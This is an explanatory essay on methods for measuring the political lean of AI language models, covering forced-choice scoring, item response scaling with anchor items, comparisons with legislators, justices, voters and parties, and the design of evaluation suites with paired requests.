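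Part of the conflict probably comes from how researchers score neutral answers. Suppose a model writes freely about 100 issues and takes the left-wing side on 30, the right-wing side on 10 and neither side on 60. When forced to choose on those 60, it picks the left-wing side on 42 and the right-wing side on 18.

| Method | Left | Right | Lean to the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text, neutral answers counted | 30% | 10% | 20 points |
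| Forced choice | 72% | 28% | 44 points |
| Free text, neutral answers left out | 75% | 25% | 50 points |

Forced choice appears to more than double the model's lean if researchers count the neutral answers, but to reduce it slightly if they leave those answers out. Faulborn and colleagues counted neutral answers, whereas Mahajan and colleagues left them out.

The order of the options also affects whether forced choice exaggerates or mutes a model's opinions. If the order is fixed, a preference for one label can look like a strong opinion. If the researcher shuffles the options, that preference averages out but dilutes any real opinion. Studies also test different models. In 2024, GPT-4 almost never chose an option even when pressed, while Mistral 7B always did, so removing the pressure would change their scores by very different amounts.

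## Comparing scores across question sets and over time

A model may give the left-wing answer to 60% of one question set and 70% of another just because the second contains more statements that a left-leaning respondent would easily agree with. To compare the scores, a researcher needs something that both tests share, such as a set of identical questions (anchor items) or respondents who took both.

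### What two tests have to share

The scale in an item response model has no natural zero or unit. If an analyst doubles every distance on the scale, moves everything 0.6 to the right and halves every item's discrimination, the model predicts exactly the same answers. Two tests that researchers analyse separately therefore produce two scales, with unknown numbers A and B between them:

position on test 2 = A × (position on test 1) + B

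Anchor items can be used to calculate A and B. Suppose two anchors have cutpoints at −0.4 and 0.6 on the first scale, and at −0.2 and 1.8 on the second. The gap between them has doubled, so A is 2, and B must be 0.6. A model at 0.3 on the first test would be at 1.2 on the second. A model that scores 0.9 on the second test is therefore to its left, even though 0.9 is higher than 0.3. The same calculation works with respondents who took both tests, using their positions on the two scales instead of the cutpoints.

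Either kind of link works only if the shared element stayed the same. Political scientists who put different kinds of votes on one scale have often linked them by assuming that a few chosen legislators had the same preferences in both. *Multiple Ideal Points* (Moser, Rodríguez and Lofland, 2021) instead estimates from the votes which legislators have the same preferences in both. Its method can then test whether a particular member votes more conservatively on agriculture than on defence. Even this method needs some legislators whose preferences are the same in both. If everyone were one unit more conservative on agriculture, the votes would look the same as if nobody's preferences differed and all the cutpoints on agriculture votes had shifted instead.

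### Models beside legislators, justices and voters

Aldahoul and colleagues compared 43 models with three groups of Americans:

| Comparison | Items | Role given to the model | People on the scale | Scaling method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congress | 1,221 floor votes since 2007 | House member | 1,327 members | W-NOMINATE, two dimensions |
| Supreme Court | 1,749 cases, 2006–2026 | Justice | 16 justices | Item response model, one dimension |
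| Voters | 46 survey questions | Voter | 60,000 voters | Principal components, one dimension |

W-NOMINATE is a version of Poole and Rosenthal's method. Principal components analysis finds the weighted sum of answers that varies most between respondents, which in this case captured 32% of the variation. In each comparison, the researchers added the models' answers to the table of human answers and estimated everyone's position together. The items that models and people both answered provide the link. (Each comparison includes 40 to 42 of the models.)

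Compared with members of Congress, the models looked moderate on the main dimension. They were to the left of most Republicans and spread over nearly the whole gap between the parties. The results on the second dimension, which the paper associates with civil rights, are hard to interpret. The paper calls the upper end of this axis conservative and places most models above the Republicans, but it also describes those models as more liberal than the median Democrat.

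The paper also describes most models as moderate compared with Supreme Court justices, though none was as conservative as John Roberts or Anthony Kennedy, and a few were more liberal than Ketanji Brown Jackson. When the researchers simply counted agreements, most models sided about equally often with justices appointed by each party, partly because so many cases are decided unanimously or nearly unanimously.

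Compared with voters, every model was on the Democratic side. Strong Democrats averaged −3 and strong Republicans +4.2. GPT-4o and several others were well to the left of the average strong Democrat, and the most conservative models, such as Claude 4.6 Sonnet, were only slightly to the right of the average weak Democrat.

A common scale can be unreliable even for people. Brett Kavanaugh took Anthony Kennedy's seat in 2018, so the two never voted on the same case. Comparing them depends on the justices who sat with both, and on the models, which answered cases from both periods. The scale puts Kavanaugh closer to the centre than Kennedy, which is surprising because Kennedy was often the swing vote. The models are also 40 of the 56 respondents, so their answers help define the scale they are placed on. Their influence is negligible on the scale that includes 60,000 voters.

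### What explains the different results?

The items, the role, the reference group and the scaling method all change from one comparison to the next, so the study can't show how much each contributes.

Changing the reference group can make the same answers look moderate or extreme, but it would mostly leave the models in the same order. It therefore can't fully explain the difference between scores on congressional votes and scores on the voter survey, because the order changed a lot between the two. GLM 5 Turbo was among the most conservative models on congressional votes and among the most liberal on the survey, and Phi 3.5 MoE was the reverse.

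There is good evidence that the items matter. Aldahoul and colleagues measured how consistently each model took one side. They coded every survey answer as +1 if it was conservative and −1 if it was liberal, then calculated the variance, which for such answers is

variance = 1 − m²

where m is the average answer. A respondent who always takes the same side has a variance of 0, and one who splits evenly has a variance of 1. The models averaged 0.60 on the survey, which corresponds to taking one side about 82% of the time. For court cases, the researchers coded whether a model matched the usual vote of Republican-appointed or Democratic-appointed justices. The median variance was 0.99, or roughly a 55–45 split. On bills it was 0.66, or about 79–21, although the paper describes the models as split about evenly on both.

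Aldahoul and colleagues suggest that the text of a bill or a case rarely makes clear which side is conservative. A legislator knows who wrote a bill and how party leaders want members to vote, while the model is given only a description. An item can therefore separate legislators sharply by ideology but barely separate models, yet joint scaling assumes that it works the same way for both. A model that answered at random on every bill would score somewhere between the parties, so some of the models' apparent moderation on congressional bills could come from not recognising which side was conservative.

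The researchers tested the effect of the role only for the voter survey. They repeated its questions, along with those from the 2024 edition, using five other instructions, and compared the answers using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For 33 models, kappa averaged 0.77 across three rewordings that kept the voter role, 0.72 when the instruction gave no role, and 0.62 when it told the model to answer as a language model. The paper gives the first two figures as about 0.7 and concludes that the exact verb in the instruction makes essentially no difference.

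That conclusion is too strong. If two answers are equally common, a kappa of 0.7 means that 85% of answers stay the same, so about 14 of the 92 would change. The total score would stay the same if half of these moved in each direction, but the share of liberal answers would fall by 15 percentage points if they all moved from liberal to conservative. The averages also cover only the 33 models that took a side on at least half the items under every instruction. With the other models included, they fall to 0.67 for the rewordings and 0.62 for no role. Gemini 3.1 Pro did not take a side on any item under any of the three rewordings.

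The check still suggests that playing a voter isn't what makes most of these models look liberal. The researchers did not ask the survey questions of a model acting as a legislator or a justice, so the check doesn't cover those two roles. Asking the questions in those roles too, and scaling all the answers the same way, would isolate the effect of the role.

The scaling method may matter too. W-NOMINATE placed Llama 3.2 1B among the most liberal models on congressional votes. When the researchers instead counted how often each model voted with each party in the 118th Congress, a Llama 3.2 model was among the most Republican-leaning. This count used bills from only one Congress, so the items differed as well. The 1B model's votes are also weak evidence of its politics, because when the researchers shuffled the answer options, its agreement with its own earlier votes on bills was slightly worse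 than chance.

The three comparisons don't share any items, so they could be linked only through the models. That would require models whose positions stay the same in all three roles, and the changes in the models' order suggest that many models' positions don't.

### Strong positions that cancel out

Mistral Large isn't the only model whose position depends on the issue. Aldahoul and colleagues calculated a separate score for each issue in the 2022 survey, on a scale where 0 is the average strong Democrat and 1 is the average strong Republican. These are the scores of the median voter and three models:

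| Issue | Median voter | Claude 4.6 Sonnet | Phi 3.5 MoE | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health care | 0.39 | −0.21 | −0.21 | −0.21 |
| Gun control | 0.33 | 1.05 | 1.13 | −0.02 |
| Immigration | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Abortion | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.65 | −0.34 |
| Climate | 0.14 | 0.37 | −0.65 | −0.26 |
| Policing | 0.43 | 0.44 | 1.45 | −0.52 |
| Government spending | 0.25 | −0.24 | 0.02 | −0.24 |
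| Executive orders | 0.17 | 0.11 | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| Simple average | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.28 | −0.22 |

A simple average across issues puts Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Phi 3.5 MoE almost exactly at the median voter's position. But Claude is more conservative than the average strong Republican on guns and more liberal than the average strong Democrat on health care and spending. Phi is to the right of strong Republicans on guns and policing, and far to the left of strong Democrats on climate. GPT-4o doesn't mix right-wing and left-wing positions in this way. The average is rough because each issue has its own scale. The study's overall score weights the questions differently and puts Claude and Phi well to the left of the median voter.

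The abstract attributes the models' moderate overall positions to strong views that offset one another. The issue scores support this for some models, but about half of all the models' issue positions are to the left of the average strong Democrat, and only about 3% are to the right of the average strong Republican.

Individual issue scores are also imprecise. The survey had only four questions on immigration, and most models scored close to 0.00, 0.50 or 0.94. Changing one answer can apparently move a model's score by about half the distance between the two groups of partisans.

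Liberal and conservative positions can also cancel out in scores based on conversations. Aldahoul and colleagues gave five newer models the opening questions from 1,019 political conversations that Americans had had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Three other models then judged whether each response was liberal, conservative or neutral. Subtracting the conservative share from the liberal share gives a net liberal lean of 6 points for the original GPT responses and 7 for Grok 4.1 Fast. But the judges called 81% of the GPT responses neutral, compared with 66% of Grok's. Grok's responses were more often liberal and also more often conservative, depending on the topic. On questions about war and the military, for example, Grok was the only model that leaned conservative.

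The other four models had net leans of 12 to 24 points. These questions came from users and gave the model no role, so the result is useful evidence of a general liberal lean. However, the judges agreed only modestly (an average kappa of 0.38), and a different panel of models might have classified different answers as neutral.

### Placing models among parties

*Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* uses parties instead of individuals as the reference group. The researchers collected 2,701 motions from the Netherlands, 10,584 from Norway and 2,480 from Spain, and had up to nine models per country vote on them. They wanted to place the models on two scales from the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which political scientists rate parties. One scale is economic, and the other runs from green and libertarian to traditional and authoritarian.

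Experts have not rated the models, so the researchers learned a formula from the parties. They used partial least squares regression, which looks for patterns in the parties' votes that go with the experts' ratings. In simplified form, the result is

position = c + w_1 v_1 + w_2 v_2 + …

where v_1 is the vote on the first motion (1 for, −1 against), w_1 is that motion's weight, and c is a constant. They then put each model's votes into the same formula without changing the weights. To check it, they repeatedly left out one party, learned the formula from the rest and predicted the missing party's ratings. Votes accounted for 81–97% of the variation in the ratings.

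This is good evidence that the formula works for another party, but much weaker evidence that it works for a language model. The Dutch formula has 2,701 weights fitted to at most 15 parties, so many different sets of weights would fit those parties equally well. All of these sets would give the same position for a respondent who votes like a blend of the existing parties, but they could give different positions for one who votes in some other way. A second regression method placed the models similarly, but it was fitted to the same parties.

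Inconsistent voting would also pull a model's score towards the middle. Suppose a respondent who tosses a coin on every motion scores 5 on average. A model that votes like a party at 1 on 60% of motions and tosses a coin on the rest would score about 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 5 = 2.6. The formula can't distinguish this model from a more moderate one that always votes according to its views.

The Dutch results may show this problem. The models agreed most with left-wing and progressive parties, which are mostly at about 1 or 2 on the cultural scale, yet the formula put the models at about 5 or 6, close to the Christian Democrats. In Spain, the models lay almost on a straight diagonal line. Differences in how readily they vote "for" could produce such a line, because raising every v by the same amount always moves a model in the same direction.

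Models and parties didn't face quite the same items, either. Parties know who proposed a motion when they vote, but the models saw only the text setting out what it would do. In another experiment that added a party's name, most models became less willing to support motions from right-wing parties. GPT-4o mini did so in all three countries.

The simple rates of agreement are more convincing than the positions on the map because they don't depend on the formula. In all three parliaments, the models generally agreed most with left-wing parties and least with far-right parties. But a model that supports nearly every motion will agree most with whichever parties support the most motions, whatever its politics. The study tested mostly small models, along with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, so current models may give different results.

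### A century of civil rights votes

Comparing scores over time is harder because the questions and the respondents can change at the same time. The standard scores for the US Congress link one period to the next through members who serve in several Congresses. This requires assuming that each member's position stays constant or moves in a straight line during a career. On these scores, Democrats and Republicans are now further apart than at any time since the Civil War.

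Bateman, Clinton and Lapinski tested this in *A House Divided?* by using the scores to predict how legislators from different periods would have voted on the same questions. One was an 1877 proposal to stop the army from keeping the peace at polling places, where it could protect Black voters in the South. The other was a 1922 bill against lynching. According to the scores, modern Democrats would have supported the 1877 proposal and opposed the anti-lynching bill. Also according to the scores, John Lewis, the civil rights leader who later represented Georgia, would have been less willing to let the army protect Black voters than Alexander Stephens, the former vice president of the Confederacy.

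These absurd predictions follow from how the scale works. It arranges members by who votes with whom, regardless of what the votes are about. Democrats are therefore always on the left and Republicans on the right, even though the parties exchanged positions on civil rights.

Bateman and colleagues first tried using only votes on civil rights. This put the parties in the right order in each period, but it made modern Republicans look like the Southern Democrats of the 1870s. A series of voting rights laws shows what went wrong. The 1957 Civil Rights Act moved policy left and became the new status quo. The 1960 act moved it further, and the 1965 Voting Rights Act much further. Since the status quo and the proposals both moved left, the cutpoints should have moved left too, but the estimated cutpoints moved right.

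The explanation is that support for these laws grew. In 2006 the House renewed the Voting Rights Act by 390 votes to 33. That result could mean either that most members had moved left since the 1950s, or that the vote's cutpoint was so far to the right that only the most conservative members opposed the bill. Because the statistical model had no information about the content of the laws, its estimates matched the second explanation.

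The researchers supplied that information by filling in votes that members never had the chance to cast. A member who voted in 1982 to renew the stronger Voting Rights Act of 1965 would presumably have voted for the modest 1957 act, so they added a yes vote on the 1957 act. They also added a no vote on the 1965 act for members who had opposed the 1957 act, since those members would presumably have opposed the stronger law too. They didn't make the reverse inferences, because someone could support the modest law and oppose the strong one. They linked only bills on the same basic issue, so a vote for the Voting Rights Act didn't count as support for the 1964 Civil Rights Act, which dealt more with discrimination in commerce.

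Adding these votes changed the estimates. The two parties' medians were at about −0.5 and 0.75 in 1877 and at about −0.5 and 0 in 2009, so the later gap was 40% as large and lay entirely in what had been the liberal half of the scale. The parties have still moved apart on civil rights since the 1970s, but the disagreement is much narrower than it was after the Civil War. Votes on Social Security showed a similar but smaller effect.

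By adding inferred votes, the researchers may have built in the result they expected. They could check some of the inferences because many members had voted on more than one of the linked bills. Of 4,166 such cases, 358 (about 9%) went against the rule. Adding only a random quarter of the inferred votes led to similar conclusions. The results still depend on historical judgement, and the method has few votes to use when leaders keep an issue from coming to a vote, as Democrats did with race during the New Deal.

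### Repeated resolutions at the United Nations

Researchers commonly measure how similar two countries' foreign policies are by how often the countries vote together in the UN General Assembly. This measure changes with the agenda. Suppose two countries always agree on development and always disagree on the Middle East. In a year with 20 votes on development and 10 on the Middle East, they agree 67% of the time. If a war increases the number of Middle East votes to 40, they agree only 33% of the time, although neither has changed its views.

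*Estimating Dynamic State Preferences from United Nations Voting Data* (Bailey, Strezhnev and Voeten, 2017) solves this problem with anchor items. The General Assembly votes on very similar resolutions year after year, so the paper matches these and uses them to connect the scales for different years. If a country switches from no to yes on a repeated resolution, this suggests the country has moved. If it gives the same answers to the repeated resolutions but votes with the United States less often overall, the agenda has probably changed. The paper's estimates cover 1946 to 2012 and are less sensitive to changes in the agenda than earlier measures were.

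This approach treats a repeated resolution as the same item, but its cutpoint can change when the world changes, even if the wording stays the same. For example, a call to strengthen sanctions is more radical when strict sanctions are already in force. Bateman and colleagues avoid this assumption for civil rights by specifying only the order of the cutpoints, but this requires studying each law.

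Even with anchors, scores from different sessions may not be comparable. *Online Supplementary Material to Decision-Making in the United Nations General Assembly* (2024) repeats the UN estimates using the same code and a fuller record of votes. Within each session, the correlation between the old and new positions was close to 1. If they were also on the same scale, a regression of the new positions on the old would have a constant of 0 and a slope of 1. In the first session, the constant was −1.08 and the slope was 1.17. In the 74th, they were 0.12 and 1.02. A country that was at 0 in both sessions in the old estimates would therefore have moved by 1.2 points in the new ones.

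The researchers also report that the repeated draws used to compute some of their new estimates had not settled on stable values, so the fuller data may not account for the whole difference. The difference still affects conclusions about change. In one earlier study, Donald Trump's presidency was associated with an increase of 0.14 in the distance between the United States and other Western countries. With the new estimates, the increase was 0.05.

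### A new model and a new set of questions

The same confusion can arise when researchers track an AI model's values over time. Aldahoul and colleagues also scored the models on the 2024 edition of the voter survey. Claude 4.6 Sonnet's score on abortion fell from 0.70 with the 2022 questions to −0.21 with the 2024 ones, and its score on immigration fell from 0.50 to −0.04. Both years' scores came from the same version of the model, but the questions had changed, and so had the voters who define 0 and 1. Someone who saw only the scores and the dates might wrongly conclude that the model had moved sharply to the left.

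When a developer releases a new version, the model may change at the same time as the questions. Suppose an evaluation suite has 40 items, and its maintainers replace 20 of them between two releases. These are the shares of left-wing answers:

| Items | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 anchor items | 60% | 60% |
| 20 retired items | 60% | not asked |
| 20 new items | not asked | 80% |
| Published total | 60% | 70% |

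The published score has risen by 10 points, but the anchor items show no change, so the whole increase comes from the new items. The new items may get left-wing answers from any model, or version 2 may have moved left on subjects that the anchors don't cover.

If version 1 is still available, the researcher can find out by giving it the new items. The change in the published score splits into two parts:

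change = (version 2 on the new suite − version 1 on the new suite) + (version 1 on the new suite − version 1 on the old suite)

The first part is the difference between the models, and the second is the agenda effect. If version 1 also gives the left-wing answer to 80% of the new items, it scores 70% on the new suite, and the whole increase is an agenda effect. If version 1 gives the left-wing answer to 60% of them, it scores 60%, and the whole increase is a change in the model. The increase can also be a mixture of the two. New questions can also hide a change in the model. If version 2 had given the left-wing answer to only 40% of the anchors, the published total would have stayed at 60% despite a large move to the right on those items.

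Twenty anchor questions can't detect small changes reliably. The average might stay at 60% because three answers switched from left to right and three from right to left. If each switch was equally likely to go in either direction, the standard error of the change is √6/20, or about 12 percentage points. This result is therefore compatible with no real change or with a real move of 10 points in either direction.

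Anchors also have to keep the same meaning for both versions. Aldahoul and colleagues used a question about whether the government should increase spending on border security by $25 billion. If Congress approves the increase between the two releases, and only version 2's training data include the news, the versions are answering different questions. An anchor can also fail if its text and a preferred answer get into version 2's training data, because the answer may then change on the anchor but not on other questions.

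## How evaluation suites can correct for question choice

The best time to deal with the agenda effect is before anyone writes a question. Someone building an evaluation suite, a collection of tests to run on one model after another, can decide which population of questions the score should describe and sample from it at random. Later steps can reduce random error, show how much the result depends on the choice of questions, and detect a model trained on the test, but they can't add questions on topics that were left out of the pool.

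### Choosing where the questions come from

A sampling frame is the list from which a researcher draws a sample. Nobody has a list of all political questions, so researchers have to build a frame from something else.

In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) collected 13,374 American and Chinese news articles, used software to group them by subject, and picked 60 issues from the groups by hand, 30 about each country. They then put each issue into 100 writing requests, such as a letter to a boss or an outline for a report, in three framings and two languages, which gave 36,000 prompts for each model.

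Lim and Röttger found their issues by searching American outlets for "China" and Chinese outlets for "U.S.", so the issues about each country came from the other country's press. The issues about China include cyber-espionage and the treatment of Uyghurs, and those about the U.S. include gun violence and Boeing's safety failures. Their main finding is that a model's stance depends on both the language of the prompt and the country where the model was developed. On the issues about China, for example, DeepSeek-V3's responses were entirely favourable 10.9% of the time in English and 30.2% in Chinese. The way the issues were selected matters little for this finding, because every model wrote about the same issues in both languages, but it would matter much more for a claim about how critical a model is of China in general.

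*IssueBench* (2025), by Röttger and others, combines 212 issues, three framings of each and 3,916 request templates to make 2,490,576 prompts. The issues, framings and templates are all derived from five collections of users' conversations with AI models, so the prompts resemble what people ask for much more closely than a questionnaire does. But they reflect only the users in those collections, and combining every issue with every template gives a rarely mentioned issue as many prompts as a common one.

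*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) used real conversations to list values instead of issues. Zhang and colleagues' dilemmas started from its list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed. Such a list depends on the model as well as the users, because a value that Claude rarely expresses may be missing even if other models express it often.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses 100 topics taken from the platforms of the main American parties and from cultural debates about subjects such as parenting. Party platforms are a reasonable guide to what the parties argue about, but they leave out issues that both parties prefer to avoid.

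OpenAI applied its grading method to two samples. On about 500 prompts written for the test, its models showed moderate bias when the wording was emotionally charged. From a sample of real ChatGPT traffic, the company estimates that less than 0.01% of responses showed any sign of political bias. The two results are compatible because most conversations aren't about politics. If one response in 100 were political, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean a rate of 1% among political responses.

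Once a frame exists, the researcher can draw items from it at random. The items don't all need the same chance of selection, as long as the researcher knows what the chances were. In an earlier example, the test-maker's habits gave 600 questions with left-wing answers an 8% chance of inclusion and 400 with right-wing answers a 3% chance, so a model with a true average of −0.2 scored −0.6 on a test with 48 of the first group and 12 of the second. Dividing each group by its chance of inclusion corrects this:

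48 / 0.08 = 600 and 12 / 0.03 = 400

The weighted score is (400 − 600) / 1,000, which is −0.2. Weighting loses some precision, since the 60 unevenly weighted items carry about as much information as 48 equally weighted ones. The method can't correct for questions that had no chance of selection, because there are no answers to weight. It also can't repair most existing questionnaires, because nobody knows what chance each possible question had of being included.

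### How many items, wordings and repeats

Even a random sample of items produces random error. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) divides this error among items, prompt wordings and repeated runs. For one model's average score, a simplified version of the formula is

variance = σ_i² / n_i + σ_p² / n_p + σ_ip² / (n_i n_p) + σ_e² / (n_i n_p n_r)

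n_i is the number of items, n_p the number of prompt wordings and n_r the number of repeats of each combination. σ_i measures how much the model's answers vary from item to item, σ_p how much the wording shifts all the answers together, σ_ip how much the effect of wording varies from item to item, and σ_e how much the answer varies when the same item and wording are repeated.

The standard error is the square root of the variance. Suppose that σ_i and σ_e are both 1 and that wording has no effect:

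| Items | 1 run | 4 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| 62 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| 500 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

With 18 items, the number that count towards the economic axis of the Political Compass, the error can never fall below 0.24, because repeating the test reduces only the last term of the formula. A single run of 62 items is more precise than 100 runs of 18 items, although it collects 62 answers instead of 1,800. (If the researcher wants to describe the model's answers to those 18 statements and nothing else, the items are the whole population and the first term disappears.)

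People often mistakenly treat all 1,800 answers as independent, which would give a standard error of 0.03, about a seventh of the true figure. Didenko and colleagues cite the statistician Evan Miller's advice to average the answers to each question, then calculate the standard error from those averages. They also cite a study in which going from 1 to 20 repeats raised a reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365, on a scale from 0 to 1.

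Averaging over items reduces the noise in single answers. Plisiecki and colleagues included some questions twice in their battery. On three items repeated with identical prompts, models gave the same answer 70.5% of the time. But when the researchers averaged each model's answers to 35 other duplicated items, the two sets of averages correlated at 0.915 across 50 models. This shows that the average is reproducible for those 35 items, but not what average 35 different items would have given.

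The number of prompt wordings can matter as much as the number of items. If the standard deviation across wordings (σ_p) is 0.3, a test with 500 items and one wording has a standard error of at least 0.30, while 62 items with ten wordings can reduce it to 0.16. The wordings count as a sample only if they all measure the same thing, so they have to keep the same task, answer format and scoring. Adding items or wordings doesn't average out the effects of temperature or scoring method, so the researcher has to run the test under several settings and either average the results or report each one.

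*Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (Haller, Vamvas and colleagues, 2025) describes another way to reduce the effect of wording. The researchers showed a model one Swiss politician's answers to 60 questions and asked it to predict that person's answer to another one. They repeated this for 192 members of parliament, then compared the model's average prediction with the politicians' actual average. The scores varied less across 50 paraphrases than when the researchers asked the question without examples, and they have a clear reference point in the views of a real group.

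However, a model must be good at predicting other people's answers to do well on this test. The largest Llama 3.1 model was off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 29 for the smallest, but it also predicted individual politicians' answers much more accurately (89% against 64%). Its low "bias" may therefore result from better prediction and reveal little about the positions it would take without being given 60 answers first.

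None of these methods removes the bias of a skewed pool. Suppose the true value is −0.2 and the test-maker has the habits from the earlier example. A 60-item test would give a score of about −0.6 with a standard error of 0.10. A 600-item test drawn in the same way from a much larger pool would still give about −0.6, but the standard error would fall to 0.03, making the wrong score look more certain.

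### Showing how much the score depends on the questions

When nobody knows which question set is right, researchers can calculate the score for many defensible ones and publish the range. They don't need to collect new answers if they know how each answer affects the score. The makers of the Political Compass keep their formula secret, but *Navigating the digital spectrum* worked out the weights by submitting 372 random sets of answers to the test's website. The resulting formula reproduced new scores with a typical error of about 0.003 points on the 20-point scale.

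The simplest analysis is to rescore random subsets of the items, as the Belgian researchers did with half a million versions of one questionnaire. This shows how much the score would vary between lists drawn from the same pool. It won't reveal whether the score depends on one kind of item, since a random subset contains roughly the same mixture as the full set. Kisaalita found that certain kinds of votes in Congress could change legislators' estimated positions substantially, even though small random samples did not. Researchers can test for this kind of dependence by dropping one issue or type of item at a time.

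Aldahoul and colleagues calculated issue scores for eight topics, which show what such a report could look like. The table gives each model's average distance from the median voter. Positive numbers mean the model is to the right of that voter. One unit is the distance between the average strong Democrat and the average strong Republican.

| Weighting of the eight issues | Claude 4.6 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
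|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.04 | −0.52 |
| Equal weights, dropping one issue at a time | −0.06 to 0.13 | −0.55 to −0.46 |
| Each issue weighted between half and double its equal share | −0.19 to 0.27 | −0.63 to −0.44 |
| Any weights at all | −0.60 to 0.72 | −0.95 to −0.32 |

GPT-4o is to the left of the median voter on all eight issues, so it stays on the left however the issues are weighted. Claude is slightly to the right with equal weights but slightly to the left if the test leaves out gun control. A careful report would say that GPT-4o is left of the median voter on these issues and that whether Claude is left or right depends on which issues are included and how they are weighted. The ranges cover only the eight issues in the survey, and each issue score comes from a few questions, so the true uncertainty is larger.

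*Poli-Bias* (2026) gave seven models legally equivalent scenarios about different countries and scored how unequally each model treated the countries. In a sensitivity analysis, the researchers checked that their main result held when they excluded pairs involving a country whose statehood is disputed, and when they resampled the country pairs instead of the scenario templates.

The evaluation also included control pairs. Qwen3.5-122B scored 4.96 on the main pairs and about 2.85 on the controls, so its control score was more than half its main score. GPT-OSS-120B scored 2.87 on the main pairs, almost the same as Qwen's score on the controls. All seven models scored higher on the main pairs than on the controls, by 0.50 to 2.11 points, and this difference is better evidence of political bias than the raw scores are.

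Sensitivity reports take little work to produce, but they give a researcher some freedom to decide which alternatives count as defensible. Someone who wants a result to look robust can vary only the choices that barely affect it. Publishing the model's answer to every item lets critics try their own weights.

### Paired requests from opposing sides

Another approach is to ask for the same kind of help from both sides of a dispute and compare the responses. Suppose that a model's helpfulness on topic t is

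left-wing request: h_t + d_t / 2

right-wing request: h_t − d_t / 2

Here h_t is how willing the model is to engage with the topic, and d_t is how much more it helps the left. Subtracting one side's score from the other's leaves d_t, so caution that the model applies to everyone on a topic doesn't affect the result. The average of d_t still depends on which topics are in the test.

The test in Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) has 1,350 such pairs, one for each combination of 150 topics and nine types of task, such as persuasive essays, analysis and jokes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two responses in each pair were similarly helpful. The scores for even-handedness were:

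| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

The comparison wasn't entirely equal, because the Claude models had a system prompt with instructions to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no system prompt. The score also doesn't measure the direction of any imbalance, so a model that always favours the left could get the same score as one that favours each side on half the topics. Anthropic acknowledges that it gave every topic equal weight and focused on American politics, and suggests that an ideal test might weight topics by their importance to the public.

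OpenAI's test has five questions on each of 100 topics, ranging from a charged liberal version to a charged conservative one. GPT-5 grades each response individually, rather than in pairs, for five faults, such as expressing personal political opinions or covering only one side. Scores range from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The older model o3 had the worst average, 0.138, and OpenAI reports that GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Charged liberal questions affected the models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did. A score of zero isn't a realistic target, because even OpenAI's own reference answers didn't achieve it.

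In September 2026, Anthropic reused its 1,350 pairs to test Claude Mythos 5.1. Without a system prompt, the model scored 98.3%, compared with 94.9% for Mythos 5. The improvement came from requests for humorous political stories and requests to persuade the user. Mythos 5.1 is now 1.7 percentage points short of a perfect score, equivalent to about 23 pairs, so the test can hardly distinguish the best models any more.

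A high score on one paired test doesn't guarantee a high score on another. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, put together 50 pairs of subjects from opposite sides of American politics, such as Obama and Reagan or socialism and capitalism, and asked models to argue for and against each subject. They graded helpfulness separately from consistency of framing, which covers things like adding caveats to only one side:

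| Model | Anthropic's test | Helpfulness | Consistent framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 72.8% | 40.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 76.3% | 38.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82% | 78.8% | 33.2% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 71.5% | 25.2% |

The percentages in different columns aren't directly comparable. The framing score averages grades of no bias, slight bias and frequent bias, so a model with slight bias in every pair would presumably get 50%. Even so, GPT-5.5's results show that a model can help both sides about equally while describing them in noticeably different ways.

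Phan and colleagues measure both consistency of framing and helpfulness because a model can do well on either one for the wrong reason. A model can frame both sides consistently by hedging everything, which makes it unhelpful, or be very helpful by writing any propaganda a user requests, which slants each response. When the researchers gave Claude models Anthropic's public instruction to be even-handed, consistency of framing rose and helpfulness fell by about the same amount. A test with only one of the measures would have shown a clear improvement or a clear decline, depending on which it used.

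Pairing also creates a selection problem, since someone has to decide which subjects are equivalent. In one of Phan and colleagues' examples, GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity but declined to write a general attack on Islam. Whether that is political bias depends partly on whether the two requests are equivalent, which may vary by country because each religion's social position does.

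### Open-ended answers and longer conversations

Most of these tests collect free text, so they avoid the problems of forced choice. But people often discuss politics with a chatbot over several messages, and its behaviour can change along the way. Khetan and Khetan, in *PoliticsBench*, tested eight models on 20 scenarios that developed in stages and required the models to weigh competing pressures and make decisions. At the peak stages, the models strongly expressed about 0.75 more of the ten value dimensions than when asked direct political questions. Their commitment to a stance rose by about 1.4 points on a five-point scale between the first stage and the decision.

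These scenarios bring out values that direct questions miss, but some of the increase probably comes from the design, because a scenario that ends in a decision pushes the model to take a position. The models' answers also became more sensitive to paraphrasing in the later stages.

Longer conversations also take more messages per item. All the messages in a scenario concern the same situation, so the number of items is closer to the number of scenarios than to the number of messages. When the item standard deviation is 1, a set of 20 scenarios gives a standard error of at least 0.22, about the same as the 18 economic statements in the Political Compass give.

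When each message in a test depends on the model's last answer, two models that start with the same question can get different ones later. In Anthropic's multi-turn tests, another Claude model plays the user, following a written description of the person's aims and tactics. Simulated users make the conversations more realistic, but they let the model under test partly determine its own questions. Researchers can limit the problem by also using some fixed scripts.

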